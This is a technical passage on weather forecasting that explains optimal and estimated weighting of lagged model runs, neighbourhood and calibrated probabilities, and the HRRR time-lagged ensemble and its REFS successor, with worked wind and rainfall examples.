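To see why the older run's weight reaches zero and then changes sign, write the error of the weighted mean as

e₁ + w₂(x₂ − x₁).

A weighted average moves the newest forecast a fraction w₂ of the way towards the older one. This can help only if the newest run's error is correlated with the difference between the two forecasts. Their covariance is rσ₁σ₂ − σ₁², which is zero when r = σ₁/σ₂, or 0.83 in this example. Knowing that the older forecast was higher then doesn't help the forecaster judge whether the newest one is too high, so the best weight for the older run is zero.

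When the correlation is above 0.83, the covariance is positive, so the newest run tends to be too high when the older run is higher still. This would happen if each new analysis corrected only part of the previous error, so that the runs approached the truth from one side without reaching it. The best forecast then lies beyond the newest run, on the side away from the older one. If the older run predicted 9 m/s and the newest predicts 11 m/s, the weights for a correlation of 0.9 give 11.6 m/s, while those for 0.5 give 10.4 m/s.

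The squared error is a quadratic function of w₂, so giving the older run twice its best weight produces the same error as leaving it out. Equal weights therefore beat the newest run alone only when the older run's best weight is above one quarter, which is equivalent to the earlier condition q² + 2rq < 3.

### What an older run contributes

A first-order autoregressive process, in which each day's value is φ times the previous day's value plus random noise, shows why an older run can have a positive weight. Trenary and colleagues calculated the errors of forecasts that start from the true value and follow the same rule with their own noise. At a lead time of i days, the mean squared error is 2V(1 − φ²ⁱ), where V is the variance of the process. Half of this error comes from the noise in the real process and half from the noise in the forecast. Two runs for the same day share the error from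 the real process's noise after the newer run starts, but each has separate error from its own forecast noise.

Put these values into the two-run formula, with the newest run at lead time i and the older one at lead time k. The older run's best weight is

(1 − φ²ⁱ) / [2(1 − φ²ᵏ)].

With φ = 0.95, the older run's weight is 0.26 for runs one and two days ahead, and 0.47 for runs ten and eleven days ahead. If the forecasts had no noise of their own, the weight would be zero at every lead time. In this process, an older run contains no information about the real weather that the newest lacks, so it helps only by averaging out the forecasts' random detail. DelSole and colleagues prove that, for any number of runs, the best weights in this process are positive and decrease with the run's age.

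At very short lead times, the differences between successive runs of a weather model are not random, because the runs apply the same equations to similar starting states. Averaging therefore has little independent detail to remove until the runs have diverged. This fits the earlier result for the Madden–Julian oscillation, where combining runs helped only beyond a week.

### Negative weights and weights that rise with age

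Earlier studies of real forecasts had found negative weights, and weights that were larger for the oldest run than for some newer ones. Either pattern could have resulted from limited data. To explain them, DelSole and colleagues calculated the weights for a range of idealised error matrices with no sampling error, and both patterns still appeared.

Negative weights are most likely when errors grow quickly with lead time and are highly correlated. For example, four runs might have typical errors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 m/s, from newest to oldest, with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair. The best weights, in the same order, are then 0.82, 0.36, 0.03 and −0.21. They give a typical error of 0.97 m/s, compared with 1.00 for the newest run and 1.06 for the plain mean. Applying these weights to the four noon winds of 11, 12, 9 and 8 m/s gives a forecast of 11.9 m/s, nearly 2 m/s above the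 plain mean.

A forecaster who distrusts the negative weight can rule out negative weights and solve the problem again. The newest run then gets a weight of 0.73, the next gets 0.27, and the two oldest get zero, so the calculation also determines how many runs to use. The typical error rises only to 0.98 m/s, and the forecast becomes 11.3 m/s.

DelSole and colleagues acknowledge that a single correlation for every pair of lagged runs is unrealistic, so they also let the correlation fall with the gap between starting times, from r for neighbouring runs to r² for the next nearest, then r³, and so on. When the mean squared error grew along an S-shaped curve, some weights were negative. When it grew in a straight line, the weights stayed positive but curved upwards towards the oldest run. When it did not grow at all, the weights formed a U, with the newest and oldest runs getting the most weight.

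For runs of equal skill, the U-shaped weights are found by giving the newest and oldest runs 1 each and every run between them 1 − r, then scaling the weights to sum to 1. With five runs and r = 0.8, the weights are 0.38, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.38. The middle runs get less weight because each has close neighbours on both sides that repeat most of what it contains, while the newest and oldest runs have a close neighbour on only one side.

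In the most extreme case, all runs have the same error variance, and the correlation between their errors falls linearly with the time between them. The best average then puts half the weight on the newest run and half on the oldest, however steep the decline. For example, suppose three runs each have an error variance of 1, with error correlations of 0.9 between neighbouring runs and 0.8 between the outer two. The average of the outer two has an error covariance of (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9 with each of them and (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9 with the middle run. The weights are best when these covariances are all equal, so the middle run gets no weight.

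These patterns make little difference to the forecast. In the five-run example, the best weights give a typical error of 0.83 times that of a single run, equal weights give 0.85, and averaging just the newest and oldest runs gives 0.84. Equal skill is also a poor assumption for tomorrow's weather, but it becomes reasonable when the whole set of runs spans a small part of a long lead time, as in seasonal forecasting.

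Trenary and colleagues found a mild version of the same shape for the Madden–Julian oscillation. At a lead time of ten days, the weights fell with age and then rose a little for the oldest run. Random noise in individual covariances was an unlikely cause of the rise, because they had calculated the weights from their smooth formula for the error covariances. Further tests traced the rise to the way the covariance fell as the gap between runs grew. Weighting reduced the error at lead times beyond about ten days and helped most in large ensembles, where it gave the oldest runs weights close to zero. The best number of runs was nearly the same with or without weights.

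Weighting the runs helped less in forecasts of El Niño. Trenary, DelSole and colleagues (2018), in *Monthly ENSO Forecast Skill and Lagged Ensemble Size*, studied forecasts of monthly sea-surface temperature in the central and eastern tropical Pacific, again from the American CFSv2 model. With four runs a day, the plain average had its smallest error when it combined runs started over one to eight days, depending on the lead time. A plain average of about that size was nearly as accurate as the weighted one. When the ensemble included too many old runs, the error of the plain average rose slowly, while that of the weighted average stayed level. Both studies calculated the benefit of weighting from the same fitted covariances that had supplied the weights, which makes the benefit look somewhat larger than it is.

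### Hourly runs over the United States

Lu and colleagues tested both kinds of average in a setting where the newest run is not always the best. They used forecasts from November and December 2003 by the Rapid Update Cycle (RUC), an American regional model with a 40-km grid that started a new run every hour. Their one-hour forecasts averaged eight runs, started 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 12 hours before the valid time. The forecasts for two and three hours ahead used only the older of these runs. They compared the forecasts with weather-balloon measurements of temperature, wind, humidity and the height of pressure surfaces, made twice a day at about 92 stations.

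The plain mean usually had a smaller average absolute error than the newest run. The improvement ranged from a few per cent to about 10 per cent and was generally smaller for wind and at upper levels. The one-hour wind forecast at 250 hPa, roughly 10 km up, did not improve.

Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to how errors changed with the age of the run. Wind errors fell steadily as the starting time approached the valid time, so the plain mean averaged the best forecast with worse ones. Errors in height and humidity fell at first but rose again in the last one to three hours. New observations disturb the balance between the model's pressure and wind fields, and the model needs time to settle, a problem forecasters call spin-up. Averaging smoothed out these early disturbances, so older runs can improve even a one-hour forecast for reasons unrelated to uncertainty about the weather.

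For the unequal weights they used multiple linear regression, which fits

forecast = a + Σ bᵢxᵢ

to past observations. They trained the weights on one month and tested them on the other, then swapped the months. The weighted forecasts beat the plain mean for all four quantities, at every level tested and at all three lead times. For wind, almost the whole weight went to the one-hour-old run, and the others got small weights of alternating sign. For height and humidity the weights were spread more widely, and in places even the 12-hour-old run had a substantial one. Training on December instead of November gave a similar pattern, which suggests that the weights were not mere noise.

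Part of the regression's success may come from how it differs from the DelSole formula. The constant a removes bias, which the plain mean retained, and Lu and colleagues did find slight biases in the ensemble. The weights can also sum to less than one, which pulls the forecast towards its average. A fairer comparison would have been with the plain mean after the same correction, a + b·x̄, which has only two numbers to fit. The test also covers just two winter months, although swapping them meant the regression was tested on new data.

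### Weights that follow the latest observations

All the weights so far stay fixed from day to day. A forecaster may instead want to favour whichever run is doing best today. By the time a forecast is needed, all the runs have predicted the past few hours, so the forecaster can compare those predictions with what happened.

Raynaud, Pannekoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Application of a Bayesian weighting for short-range lagged ensemble forecasting*, tested unequal weights with AROME-France, a Météo-France model detailed enough to simulate individual storm clouds. Their lagged set combined the current perturbed ensemble with those started 6 and 12 hours earlier. Each member's weight depended on how likely the latest observations would be if that member were right. The weights reflected differences in quality between the three starting times, but they did not noticeably improve the forecasts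 compared with equal weights.

Such schemes can give nearly all the weight to one run because of a small advantage in the early hours. Suppose two runs miss an observation by 1 and 2 m/s, and that errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The likelihood of the observation is then e^1.5, or about 4.5, times higher for the better run, which gets a weight of 0.82. Ten independent observations with the same errors would raise the ratio to about three million, leaving the other run with almost no weight. Treating the observations as less informative prevents this, but also moves the weights back towards equality.

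A run's early accuracy must also last to be useful. A run that places this morning's showers correctly may be no better than the others at placing this evening's. *Object-based verification metrics applied to the evaluation and weighting* describes a variant for AROME rainfall that scores each run's early hours on the location, size and intensity of whole areas of rain, because these are more predictable than rain at a point.

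Unequal weighting is more promising for slower parts of the climate system. *Enhancing Seasonal Forecast Skills by Optimally Weighting the Ensemble from Fresh Data* (2023) used a Norwegian seasonal prediction model whose forecasts reach users about a week after the latest sea-surface temperatures they include. Weighting the members by how well they matched that extra week of data improved forecasts of past seasons. The members came from a perturbed ensemble rather than lagged runs, but the principle is the same. A warm patch of ocean can persist for months, so a member that predicts it correctly this week is likely to keep some of its advantage.

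### Estimating weights from past forecasts

The formula for the best weights assumes that R is known. In practice a forecaster estimates R from past errors, and mistakes in the estimate can add more error to the combined forecast than the ideal weights would remove. Economists have combined forecasts this way since Bates and Granger's work in 1969, and have often found that a simple average is more accurate than one with estimated weights.

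A rough calculation shows how much training data is enough. With n runs there are p = n − 1 free weights, because the last one follows from the sum. Suppose there are T independent past cases with normally distributed errors. Using estimated weights on new forecasts then raises the best possible mean squared error, M, by a fraction of about p/(T − p − 1). If a simpler forecast that needs no weights has a mean squared error of M₀, estimated weights are worthwhile only when

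T > p + 1 + pM/(M₀ − M).

In the two-run example with a correlation of 0.5, estimated weights need about 24 independent cases to beat equal weights. At a correlation of 0.9, the benchmark is the newest run alone, and estimated weights need about 45 cases to beat it. For the five equally skilful runs with U-shaped weights, they need about 92 cases to beat equal weights. These are break-even points, and a worthwhile gain requires several times as many cases.

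There are fewer independent cases than forecasts, because errors on consecutive days often come from the same weather pattern. A three-month season of daily forecasts may contain only a few dozen independent cases. Neighbouring stations also share errors, so although Lu and colleagues had roughly 60 balloon launches at each of 92 stations per month, or about 5,500 in total, they had far fewer independent cases.

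A longer archive does not always contain more cases at the lead times that the forecaster wants to combine. In the El Niño study, five years of real-time forecasts provided 58 cases at a lead time of ten days, because the model ran every day. Twelve years of past forecasts provided 12, because they were made only every fifth day and the right starting date was often missing.

The same study shows two ways an archive can distort results. In March 2016 the American forecasting centre corrected a bias in the model's starting states, and the errors jumped. Including that year would have exaggerated the growth of errors at long lead times, so Trenary and colleagues removed it. The average they subtracted to remove bias also contained false steps. For September forecasts, it changed by almost 1 °C between lead times of 31 and 32 days. Such a step, if uncorrected, makes one run look much worse than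 its neighbour and distorts the weights of both.

**Lead time.** Weights should depend on lead time, because a six-hour difference in age matters far more for a one-day forecast than for a ten-day one. But estimating weights separately for each lead time leaves less data for each estimate. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022), a four-week training period included only one week of four-week-ahead forecasts with known outcomes when the weights were due. Sharing weights across lead times avoids this shortage, but the largest errors, usually those at long range, then dominate the fit and may make the weights worse at short range. *A Multi-Scheme Ensemble Using Coopetitive Soft-Gating With Application to Power Forecasting* (2018), which combines renewable power forecasts, compromises by calculating weights for each lead time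 and smoothing them across neighbouring ones. The smooth formula of Trenary and colleagues covers all lead times at once. For the Madden–Julian oscillation, it removed the negative weights that the raw covariances had produced.

**Region and season.** Errors over mountains may grow differently from those over the sea, which is a reason to train weights separately for each region. When data are short, however, Peña and van den Dool (2008), in *Consolidation of Multimodel Forecasts by Ridge Regression*, recommend pooling neighbouring grid points, which makes the weights steadier but loses local detail. They were combining nine seasonal prediction systems with only 21 years of forecasts. It is sensible to start with one set of weights for a large area and split it only if the separate sets differ by more than chance and do better on new data. The same applies to seasons. Trenary and colleagues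 suspected that El Niño errors varied with the season, but could not separate the variation from sampling error, so they kept all months together.

When runs are highly correlated, small changes in the data can change the weights a lot. At a correlation of 0.9, the older run's weight of −0.29 would have a standard error of about 0.34 if estimated from thirty independent cases, so even its sign would be in doubt. Ridge regression makes the weights more stable by penalising large ones. For weights that sum to one, the equivalent is to add a constant κ to every diagonal entry of R before inverting it. In this example, κ = 0.08 brings the older run's weight to zero, κ = 0.5 brings it to 0.33, and larger values move it towards one half. The forecaster can choose κ by testing several values on data left out of the training.

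Opinions differ on whether to allow negative weights. Peña and van den Dool reject them for combinations of different models. They argue that no user would believe a forecast of cold weather that rests on one model's prediction of warmth, and that it is hard to build a probability distribution from negative weights. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) argue in *Too similar to combine?* that the usual practice of setting negative weights to zero has merits but is not optimal. For lagged runs, a negative weight is easy to interpret because it extends the latest change in the forecast. Keeping one is reasonable if it reappears in separate training periods and improves forecasts outside them. In the two-run example the gain is about 1 per cent, so dropping the negative weight makes little difference.

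Equal weights are the safer choice when the archive is short, the model has recently changed, or the runs differ little in skill. They are unsafe when errors grow quickly, and the simplest remedy then is to use fewer runs. Peña and van den Dool did this with the one lagged ensemble in their collection, discarding the oldest five of its 15 members and averaging the other ten equally. A forecaster with more data can test estimated weights against both an equal average of fewer runs and the newest run alone. The test should leave out whole months at a time, because selecting days at random would put parts of the same storm in both the training and the test data.

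## Getting probabilities from a handful of runs

Weights can improve a single forecast, but a crane operator who must stop work above 10 m/s needs to know how likely such a wind is. The simplest estimate is the share of runs that predict it. Two of the four noon runs in the wind example predict winds above 10 m/s, so the raw probability is 50 per cent.

Counting how many of four runs exceed a threshold can only give probabilities of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. With a threshold of 10 m/s, if one run's forecast fell from 10.1 to 9.9 m/s, the probability would drop by 25 points although the forecast had hardly changed. If another run's forecast rose from 12 to 20 m/s, the probability would stay the same.

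The values at the two ends cause the most trouble. Suppose the runs and the real weather are independent draws from the same distribution, which is the best case. An event with a true probability of 20 per cent then has a 41 per cent chance of appearing in none of the four runs. If the true probability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, an event that k of m runs predict happens a fraction

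(k + 1)/(m + 2)

of the time. With four runs, a count of 0 per cent should therefore mean 17 per cent, and a count of 100 per cent should mean 83. Real lagged runs are usually more overconfident than this because of their shared errors.

### Correcting amounts and using nearby points

The first remedy is to correct the runs before counting. Subtracting an average error works for wind, but a model may produce light rain too rarely and heavy rain too often. Quantile matching corrects each amount separately. Let F(x) be the share of past forecasts at or below x, and G the same for observations. The corrected amount is

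x′ = G⁻¹(F(x)).

Alexander, Alcott and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Hazard Products Using a Time-Lagged HRRR Ensemble*, give an example from the HRRR, the hourly American model. The heaviest 1 per cent of its six-hour rainfall forecasts started at 1.23 inches (31 mm), and the heaviest 1 per cent of analysed amounts at 1.00 inch (25 mm), so the correction changes a forecast of 1.23 inches to 1.00 inch. This makes heavy rain as frequent in the forecasts as in reality, but it cannot move a storm that a run has put in the wrong place.

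A short training record reflects the current season and model version. James, Alcott and Alexander (2017), in *Statistical Reliability of Quantitative Precipitation Forecasts from the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh*, describe a correction that uses only the last several weeks of forecasts. Four weeks contain 112 six-hour periods, so the 99th percentile at a single grid point would depend on one or two of them. With so short a record, a forecaster has to pool data from many grid points.

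The next remedy treats nearby grid points as extra members. A storm that a run places 20 km from a given point could easily have formed at that point instead, so its rain is evidence of a risk there. The table gives invented six-hour rainfall, in millimetres, for one row of grid boxes, each 10 km wide.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0 | 2 | 8 | 35 | 42 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
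| 1 hour older | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 28 | 45 | 22 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 hours older | 4 | 27 | 38 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the three runs forecast at least 25 mm in box 5, which gives a probability of 67 per cent. If the model has the HRRR's bias, however, only forecasts of 31 mm or more correspond to 25 mm of real rain. The middle run's 28 mm then falls below the threshold, and the probability drops to 33 per cent.

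Including the two boxes on each side gives each run five values instead of one. Of the 15 values in boxes 3 to 7, four reach 31 mm, two in the newest run and one in each of the others. The estimate becomes 4/15, or 27 per cent. The 15 values are far from independent, but they allow for errors in the storm's position.

The same boxes also give the probability of heavy rain somewhere within 20 km of box 5, which forecasters call a neighbourhood maximum probability. Each of the three runs has heavy rain somewhere in boxes 3 to 7, so by this count the probability is 100 per cent. It differs from the 27 per cent because it refers to a different event.

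The gap between the neighbourhood probability and the probability at a single point widens as the neighbourhood grows. A circle with a radius of 40 km covers about 5,000 square kilometres. If a storm is certain to drench 100 of them and is equally likely to hit any part of the circle, the neighbourhood probability is 100 per cent, but the probability at any one point is 2 per cent. The first figure is useful to an official deciding whether to put rescue crews on standby across a county, while someone with a single building site needs the second. A map of neighbourhood probabilities should therefore state the radius.

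Using nearby points also assumes that the storm could have formed at any of them. This is often reasonable on a plain, but much less so where a mountain ridge fixes the position of the rain, because the method then raises the forecast probability of rain in a dry valley nearby.

### Smoothing

With three runs, the neighbourhood maximum can still take only four values, and the map changes abruptly from one to the next. Smoothing averages the probabilities over a wider area. In the invented row, the chance of heavy rain within 20 km is 100 per cent for boxes 4 and 5 but lower on both sides, falling to zero at box 9. Averaging all nine boxes gives 59 per cent for box 5, which is more believable than 100 per cent from three runs.

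Probabilities are overconfident with too little smoothing and underconfident with too much. Alexander and colleagues examined this for half an inch of rain at a point in six hours and concluded that a filter of 40 to 60 km was enough. A larger filter reduces the penalty for misplaced storms but blurs real differences between mountains, valleys and weather regimes.

Smoothing also affects whether forecasters can use the map. *2017 Flash Flood and Intense Rainfall Experiment* (Perfater and Albright, 2017) covers four weeks in which forecasters and researchers rated rainfall probabilities from 1 to 10. One perturbed ensemble, the HRRRE, had no smoothing for the first two weeks and averaged 4.65. Its developers then applied a 25-km smoother, and its average rose to 5.66. The weather became harder to predict at the same time, and ratings for two ensembles with unchanged processing fell by 1.5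 and 1.7 points, so smoothing probably helped by more than the one-point rise suggests.

In a separate comparison of point probabilities from another ensemble, participants rated unsmoothed counts higher (6.44) than averages over a fixed 100-km radius (5.42), which erased small storms such as those along sea breezes. A third method scored 6.31 by using a small radius where the members agreed and a larger one, up to 100 km, where they did not. These ratings measure usefulness to a forecaster as well as accuracy, so they cannot replace a test of reliability.

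### Calibrating against past outcomes

After these steps a forecast of 70 per cent may still come true only half the time. Calibration uses past forecasts and outcomes to correct the probabilities themselves. Logistic regression is a common choice for a single event. If f is the share of runs that predict the event, the calibrated probability is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bf)),

where a and b are the values that best fit the past outcomes. With invented values of a = −2 and b = 3.2, a count of zero becomes 12 per cent, one half becomes 40 per cent, and a unanimous forecast becomes 77 per cent. The formula can include other predictors, such as the mean rainfall or whether the risk has persisted from run to run. Fitting each rainfall threshold separately can produce the absurd result that 20 mm is more likely than 10 mm. Using the same b for every threshold prevents this.

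For a quantity such as wind or temperature, a forecaster can fit a whole distribution instead. A normal distribution needs a centre and a variance, which can come from the ensemble mean x̄ and spread s:

centre = a + bx̄, variance = c + ds².

In the wind example, x̄ is 10 m/s and s² is 3.33. If the past forecasts give a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 1, the variance is 4.33 and the standard deviation is 2.08 m/s. The chance of exceeding 10 m/s stays at 50 per cent, but the chance of exceeding 13 m/s becomes 7 per cent, although none of the four runs reaches that speed. If the spread is unrelated to the size of the errors, the fitted value of d will be near zero, and the older runs can then improve only the centre of the distribution. Rain needs a different distribution, with some probability at exactly zero and a long tail towards large amounts.

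Probabilities for rare events are hard to calibrate because there are so few events at each site. An event with a 1 per cent chance per day happens about once per site in a three-month season, so forecasters usually have to pool data from different sites, as they do when estimating weights from short records.

### The High-Resolution Rapid Refresh Time-Lagged Ensemble

The HRRR-TLE, which American government researchers began testing in the mid-2010s, combines most of these steps. It uses the three most recent runs of an experimental HRRR, a model with a 3-km grid. Because those runs took about two hours to arrive, the 12 UTC product used the runs from 08, 09 and 10 UTC, according to NOAA's *2016 FFaIR Final Report*.

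According to Alcott and colleagues, the system forecasts heavy rain, winter precipitation, severe thunderstorms and aviation hazards up to 24 hours ahead. A 3-km grid is too coarse to represent a tornado, so the system identifies strongly rotating updraughts instead. Its developers planned to predict large hail from soft ice pellets in the cloud and the speed of the updraught.

The probability calculation can also use neighbouring times. For the tornado outbreak of 27 April 2011, Alexander and colleagues took two consecutive forecast hours from each of three runs, giving six forecasts, and searched within 45 km of each point. This allows for a storm that arrives an hour early or late, but the six forecasts still come from only three simulations of the weather.

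For rain, the 2017 version first corrected the amounts in each run. It then marked every grid point that had heavy rain somewhere within 40 km of it, calculated the share of marked points within 100 km of each point, and averaged those shares across the three runs. These are the same steps as in the invented row, on a larger scale.

In the 2017 experiment, participants gave the HRRR-TLE an average rating of 7.03 out of 10 during the first two weeks, which included a tropical storm, and 5.31 during the last two, when storms were scattered. The best-rated alternative, an 11-member experimental ensemble from the University of Oklahoma, scored only slightly higher, at 7.15 and 5.66. Participants often found the probabilities from all the ensembles too high. A related product, which gave the chance of heavy rain on saturated soil, averaged 5.23 on the seven days when they could rate it.

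Four hourly runs can indicate which part of a state is at risk nearly as well as a larger ensemble, but they are worse at locating individual storms. Roberts, Jirak and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of the Warn-on-Forecast System*, compared the four latest HRRR runs with an 18-member ensemble that takes in new radar data every 15 minutes. They used the fractions skill score, which compares forecast and observed storms within neighbourhoods and ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect forecast. Over 23 days in spring 2019, the larger ensemble had little advantage at a scale of about 40 km. At 9 km, its three-hour forecasts for 00 UTC had a median advantage of 0.09, and on one day it reached 0.32.

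*Exploring Hourly Updating Probabilistic Guidance in the 2021 Spring Forecasting Experiment* (Wade and Jirak, 2022) compared the four latest HRRR runs with the High-Resolution Ensemble Forecast (HREF). The HREF's ten members were one current and one older run from each of five model configurations, so half of them were also lagged, by 6 hours for the HRRR and 12 hours for the rest. The table shows how often other forecasts beat the 12 UTC HREF at predicting strong radar echoes, and how participants' ratings of the overall forecasts compared. The remaining ratings were ties.

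| Forecast | Higher skill score than HREF | Higher rating | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four HRRR runs, 12 UTC | 5.8% | 17.8% | 62.6% |
| Four HRRR runs, 15 UTC | 9.4% | 20.2% | 63.2% |
| Four HRRR runs, 18 UTC | 21.7% | 23.9% | 57.7% |
| Blend weighted by age, 18 UTC | 58.7% | 35.0% | 35.6% |
| Blend weighted by recent error, 18 UTC | 55.1% | 34.4% | 27.9% |

The 18 UTC lagged set usually performed worse than the HREF, even though it had six more hours of observations. Wade and Jirak conclude that the HREF did better because its different models covered more of the possible outcomes. Poor individual forecasts do not explain the difference, since on average the 18 UTC HRRR run located storms better than any single 12 UTC run throughout the evening. For rotating updraughts, the 18 UTC lagged set roughly matched the HREF. The test covered 23 spring days, so the results may not hold for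 winter storms.

### Lagged members in American forecasts in 2026

The HREF has since been replaced, but its successor still uses lagged runs. The National Weather Service introduced the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS) on 3 November 2026 (NOAA, 2026). Gerard (2026) notes in *Incredible rainfall causes flash flooding that leaves 2 dead in Florida* that the service discontinued the HREF the same day. The RRFS Ensemble Forecast System (REFS) replaced it.

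*RRFS/REFS Webinar* (Pyle, 2026) lists 14 members for the contiguous United States and Alaska. Six are current RRFS forecasts, one of them unperturbed, and six are the same forecasts from six hours earlier. The other two are the current HRRR run and one from six hours earlier. Half the members are again lagged, but most of the variety now comes from different starting states, boundary conditions and model physics.

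The REFS produces hourly probabilities up to 60 hours ahead, four times a day. According to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-48* (2026), the perturbed RRFS forecasts also run for 60 hours. Those started six hours earlier must therefore end 54 hours into the new cycle, so the probabilities for the last six hours use fewer members. The REFS also produces probabilities that are smoothed more or less depending on how well the members agree, a method that participants had liked in 2017.

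Pyle reports that the REFS, despite having more members, was more underdispersive than the HREF for many quantities. A likely reason is that 12 of its 14 members come from one modelling system. The RRFS also tends to predict too much rain in heavy events, so its rainfall probabilities need the same kind of correction as the HRRR's. Participants nevertheless rated the REFS and HREF similarly in spring 2026, with average ratings for the first day within about a third of a point of each other.

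Purely lagged sets are still useful for forecasting the next few hours, when forecasters want the latest radar data. According to a spring experiment note quoted by Pyle, participants rated a lagged ensemble of HRRR and RRFS runs very highly, and above the more elaborate Warn-on-Forecast system. The HRRR will continue unchanged for now, but the service may retire it as soon as 2028. An hourly set would then have to rely on the RRFS or its successor.

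### Why good weights can spoil a probability

The best weights for the mean may not suit a weighted count, which adds up the weights of the runs that predict the event. For the four noon winds, the best non-negative weights in the earlier example were 0.73 for the newest run, 0.27 for the next and zero for the other two. The two newest runs both exceed 10 m/s, so the weighted count is 100 per cent, whatever the other two predict.

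Yet the weighted mean was 11.3 m/s with a typical error of 0.98 m/s, so if its errors are normally distributed, the chance of exceeding 10 m/s is about 90 per cent. The weighted count has removed the two runs that predicted lighter winds without replacing them. By one measure, 1/Σwᵢ², the number of members falls from 4 with equal weights to 1.65 here. Negative weights are worse still, because the unrestricted weights of 0.82, 0.36, 0.03 and −0.21 give a "probability" of 118 per cent.

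Weights chosen to minimise the error of the mean may give little weight to an older run that shows an outcome the newest run misses, because that run doesn't improve the mean. It is safer to use these weights to set the centre of a distribution and to base its width on the past errors of the weighted mean. If a forecaster wants a weighted count of runs instead, the weights should minimise a probability score such as the Brier score or CRPS. The later comparison of lagged and perturbed ensembles covers Buizza's test of weighted probabilities.

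The two blends in Wade and Jirak's table kept more of the variety. In the first, the HREF's weight was the lagged set's lead time divided by the HREF's lead time. For a forecast valid at 00 UTC, the 18 UTC lagged set and the 12 UTC HREF had lead times of 6 and 12 hours, so each got half the weight. The second compared all 14 members with the latest temperature, humidity and wind, and gave the least accurate member no weight. Both blends improved on the 18 UTC lagged set, but neither was consistently better than the equally weighted HREF.

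### Testing the finished product

The basic test of probability forecasts is a reliability diagram. The forecaster groups past forecasts by probability, finds how often the event occurred in each group, and plots that frequency against the forecast probability. Reliable forecasts lie on the diagonal. Overconfident forecasts form a flatter line because events occur more often than forecast at low probabilities and less often at high ones. The following invented results are for 400 forecasts from four runs.

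| Forecast probability | Forecasts | Events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 25% | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| 50% | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| 75% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 100% | 60 | 48 | 80% |

These forecasts are overconfident at both low and high probabilities, although results from small groups of cases are uncertain. Even with 40 independent cases, the observed frequency of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. A neighbourhood probability must be compared with events observed over the same neighbourhood. Checking it against a single rain gauge would make even a perfect forecast look far too high.

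Reliability is not enough, because someone who always forecasts the climatological frequency is reliable too. The verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, distinguishes it from resolution, the ability to separate occasions on which the event is likely from those on which it is not. The Brier score combines both. If nₖ forecasts out of T give probability pₖ, the event follows with frequency oₖ, and its overall frequency is ō, then

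BS = (1/T) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/T) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The first term raises the score when reliability is poor, the second lowers it when resolution is good, and the third depends only on the weather. In the example they are 0.014, 0.068 and 0.218, which give a Brier score of 0.163. Always forecasting the overall frequency of 32 per cent would score 0.218, so the ensemble improves on climatology by 25 per cent. Replacing each raw probability with its observed frequency would raise the improvement to 31 per cent, but that gain would need to be confirmed on new forecasts. Pooling wet and dry places can also make a forecast look skilful just for giving higher probabilities in wetter places, so the climatological forecast should differ from place to place.

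Climatology is an easy opponent for tomorrow's weather. A harder one is the newest run with a fixed error distribution, which uses no older runs at all. If the newest run predicts x and its past errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the chance of exceeding a threshold c is

Φ((x − c)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the newest noon forecast of 11 m/s and an assumed σ of 2 m/s, this gives 69 per cent for 10 m/s and 16 per cent for 13 m/s. These probabilities vary smoothly and never reach 0 or 100 per cent. The lagged ensemble has to beat them on the same days, after both forecasts have had the same bias correction and the same amount of training data.

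For rain, the newest run should also get the same neighbourhood and smoothing as the ensemble. In the invented row, two of the five boxes around box 5 are wet in the newest run, so that run gives 40 per cent on its own, compared with 27 per cent from all three runs. Wade and Jirak's comparison did not include an individual HRRR run treated this way, so it does not show how much of the lagged set's skill came from the older runs and how much from the processing.

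## What the disagreement between runs says about predictability

A forecast based on a single run and a fixed error distribution has the same uncertainty every day. Adding older runs could show how uncertainty changes from day to day, because successive runs agree closely on some days and differ widely on others. Forecasters trust a forecast more when the runs agree.

That habit mixes the claim that runs disagree more on days when the forecast is likely to be poor with the claim that the size of their disagreement equals the size of the likely error. Either can be true without the other. If the spread were always half the typical error, it would rank the days perfectly but make every forecast look twice as accurate as it is. If a centre issued the same spread every day, equal to its long-run typical error, the size would be right on average but wouldn't show which days were difficult. A wind-power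 trader deciding when to be cautious mainly needs the ranking, while a crane operator who wants a safety margin in metres per second also needs the size.

### The difference between two runs

As before, let σ₁ and σ₂ be the typical errors of the newest and the older run, and r their error correlation. Subtracting one forecast from the other removes the observed value, so x₂ − x₁ = e₂ − e₁. The mean squared difference is therefore

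D² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂,

which is also the denominator in the formula for the best two-run weights. Because the observed value cancels, a forecaster can calculate the difference before the event. Any error that both runs share cancels as well.

With the earlier typical errors of 1.0 m/s for the newest run and 1.2 m/s for the older one, the typical difference D between the two runs is 1.56 m/s if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.11 m/s if the correlation is 0.5, and 0.53 m/s if it is 0.9. D equals the newest run's typical error only when the correlation is 0.6.

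Now suppose that the newest run makes the best possible use of all the information available, including everything that went into the older run. Its error must then be uncorrelated with the revision, x₁ − x₂, or the older run would still deserve some weight. The older run's error is e₂ = e₁ + (x₂ − x₁), and since the two parts are uncorrelated, their mean squares add up:

σ₂² = σ₁² + D², so D² = σ₂² − σ₁².

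In the example, D is √(1.44 − 1.00), or 0.66 m/s, while the newest run still has a typical error of 1.0 m/s.

The difference then measures how much the forecast improved between the two starting times, not how much error remains. Typical errors of 3.00 and 3.07 m/s would give almost the same difference, even though the newest run's error would be three times as large. If two runs used their information perfectly to forecast noon a year from now, both would predict the climatological 7 m/s. They would agree exactly, but both could be wrong by several metres per second.

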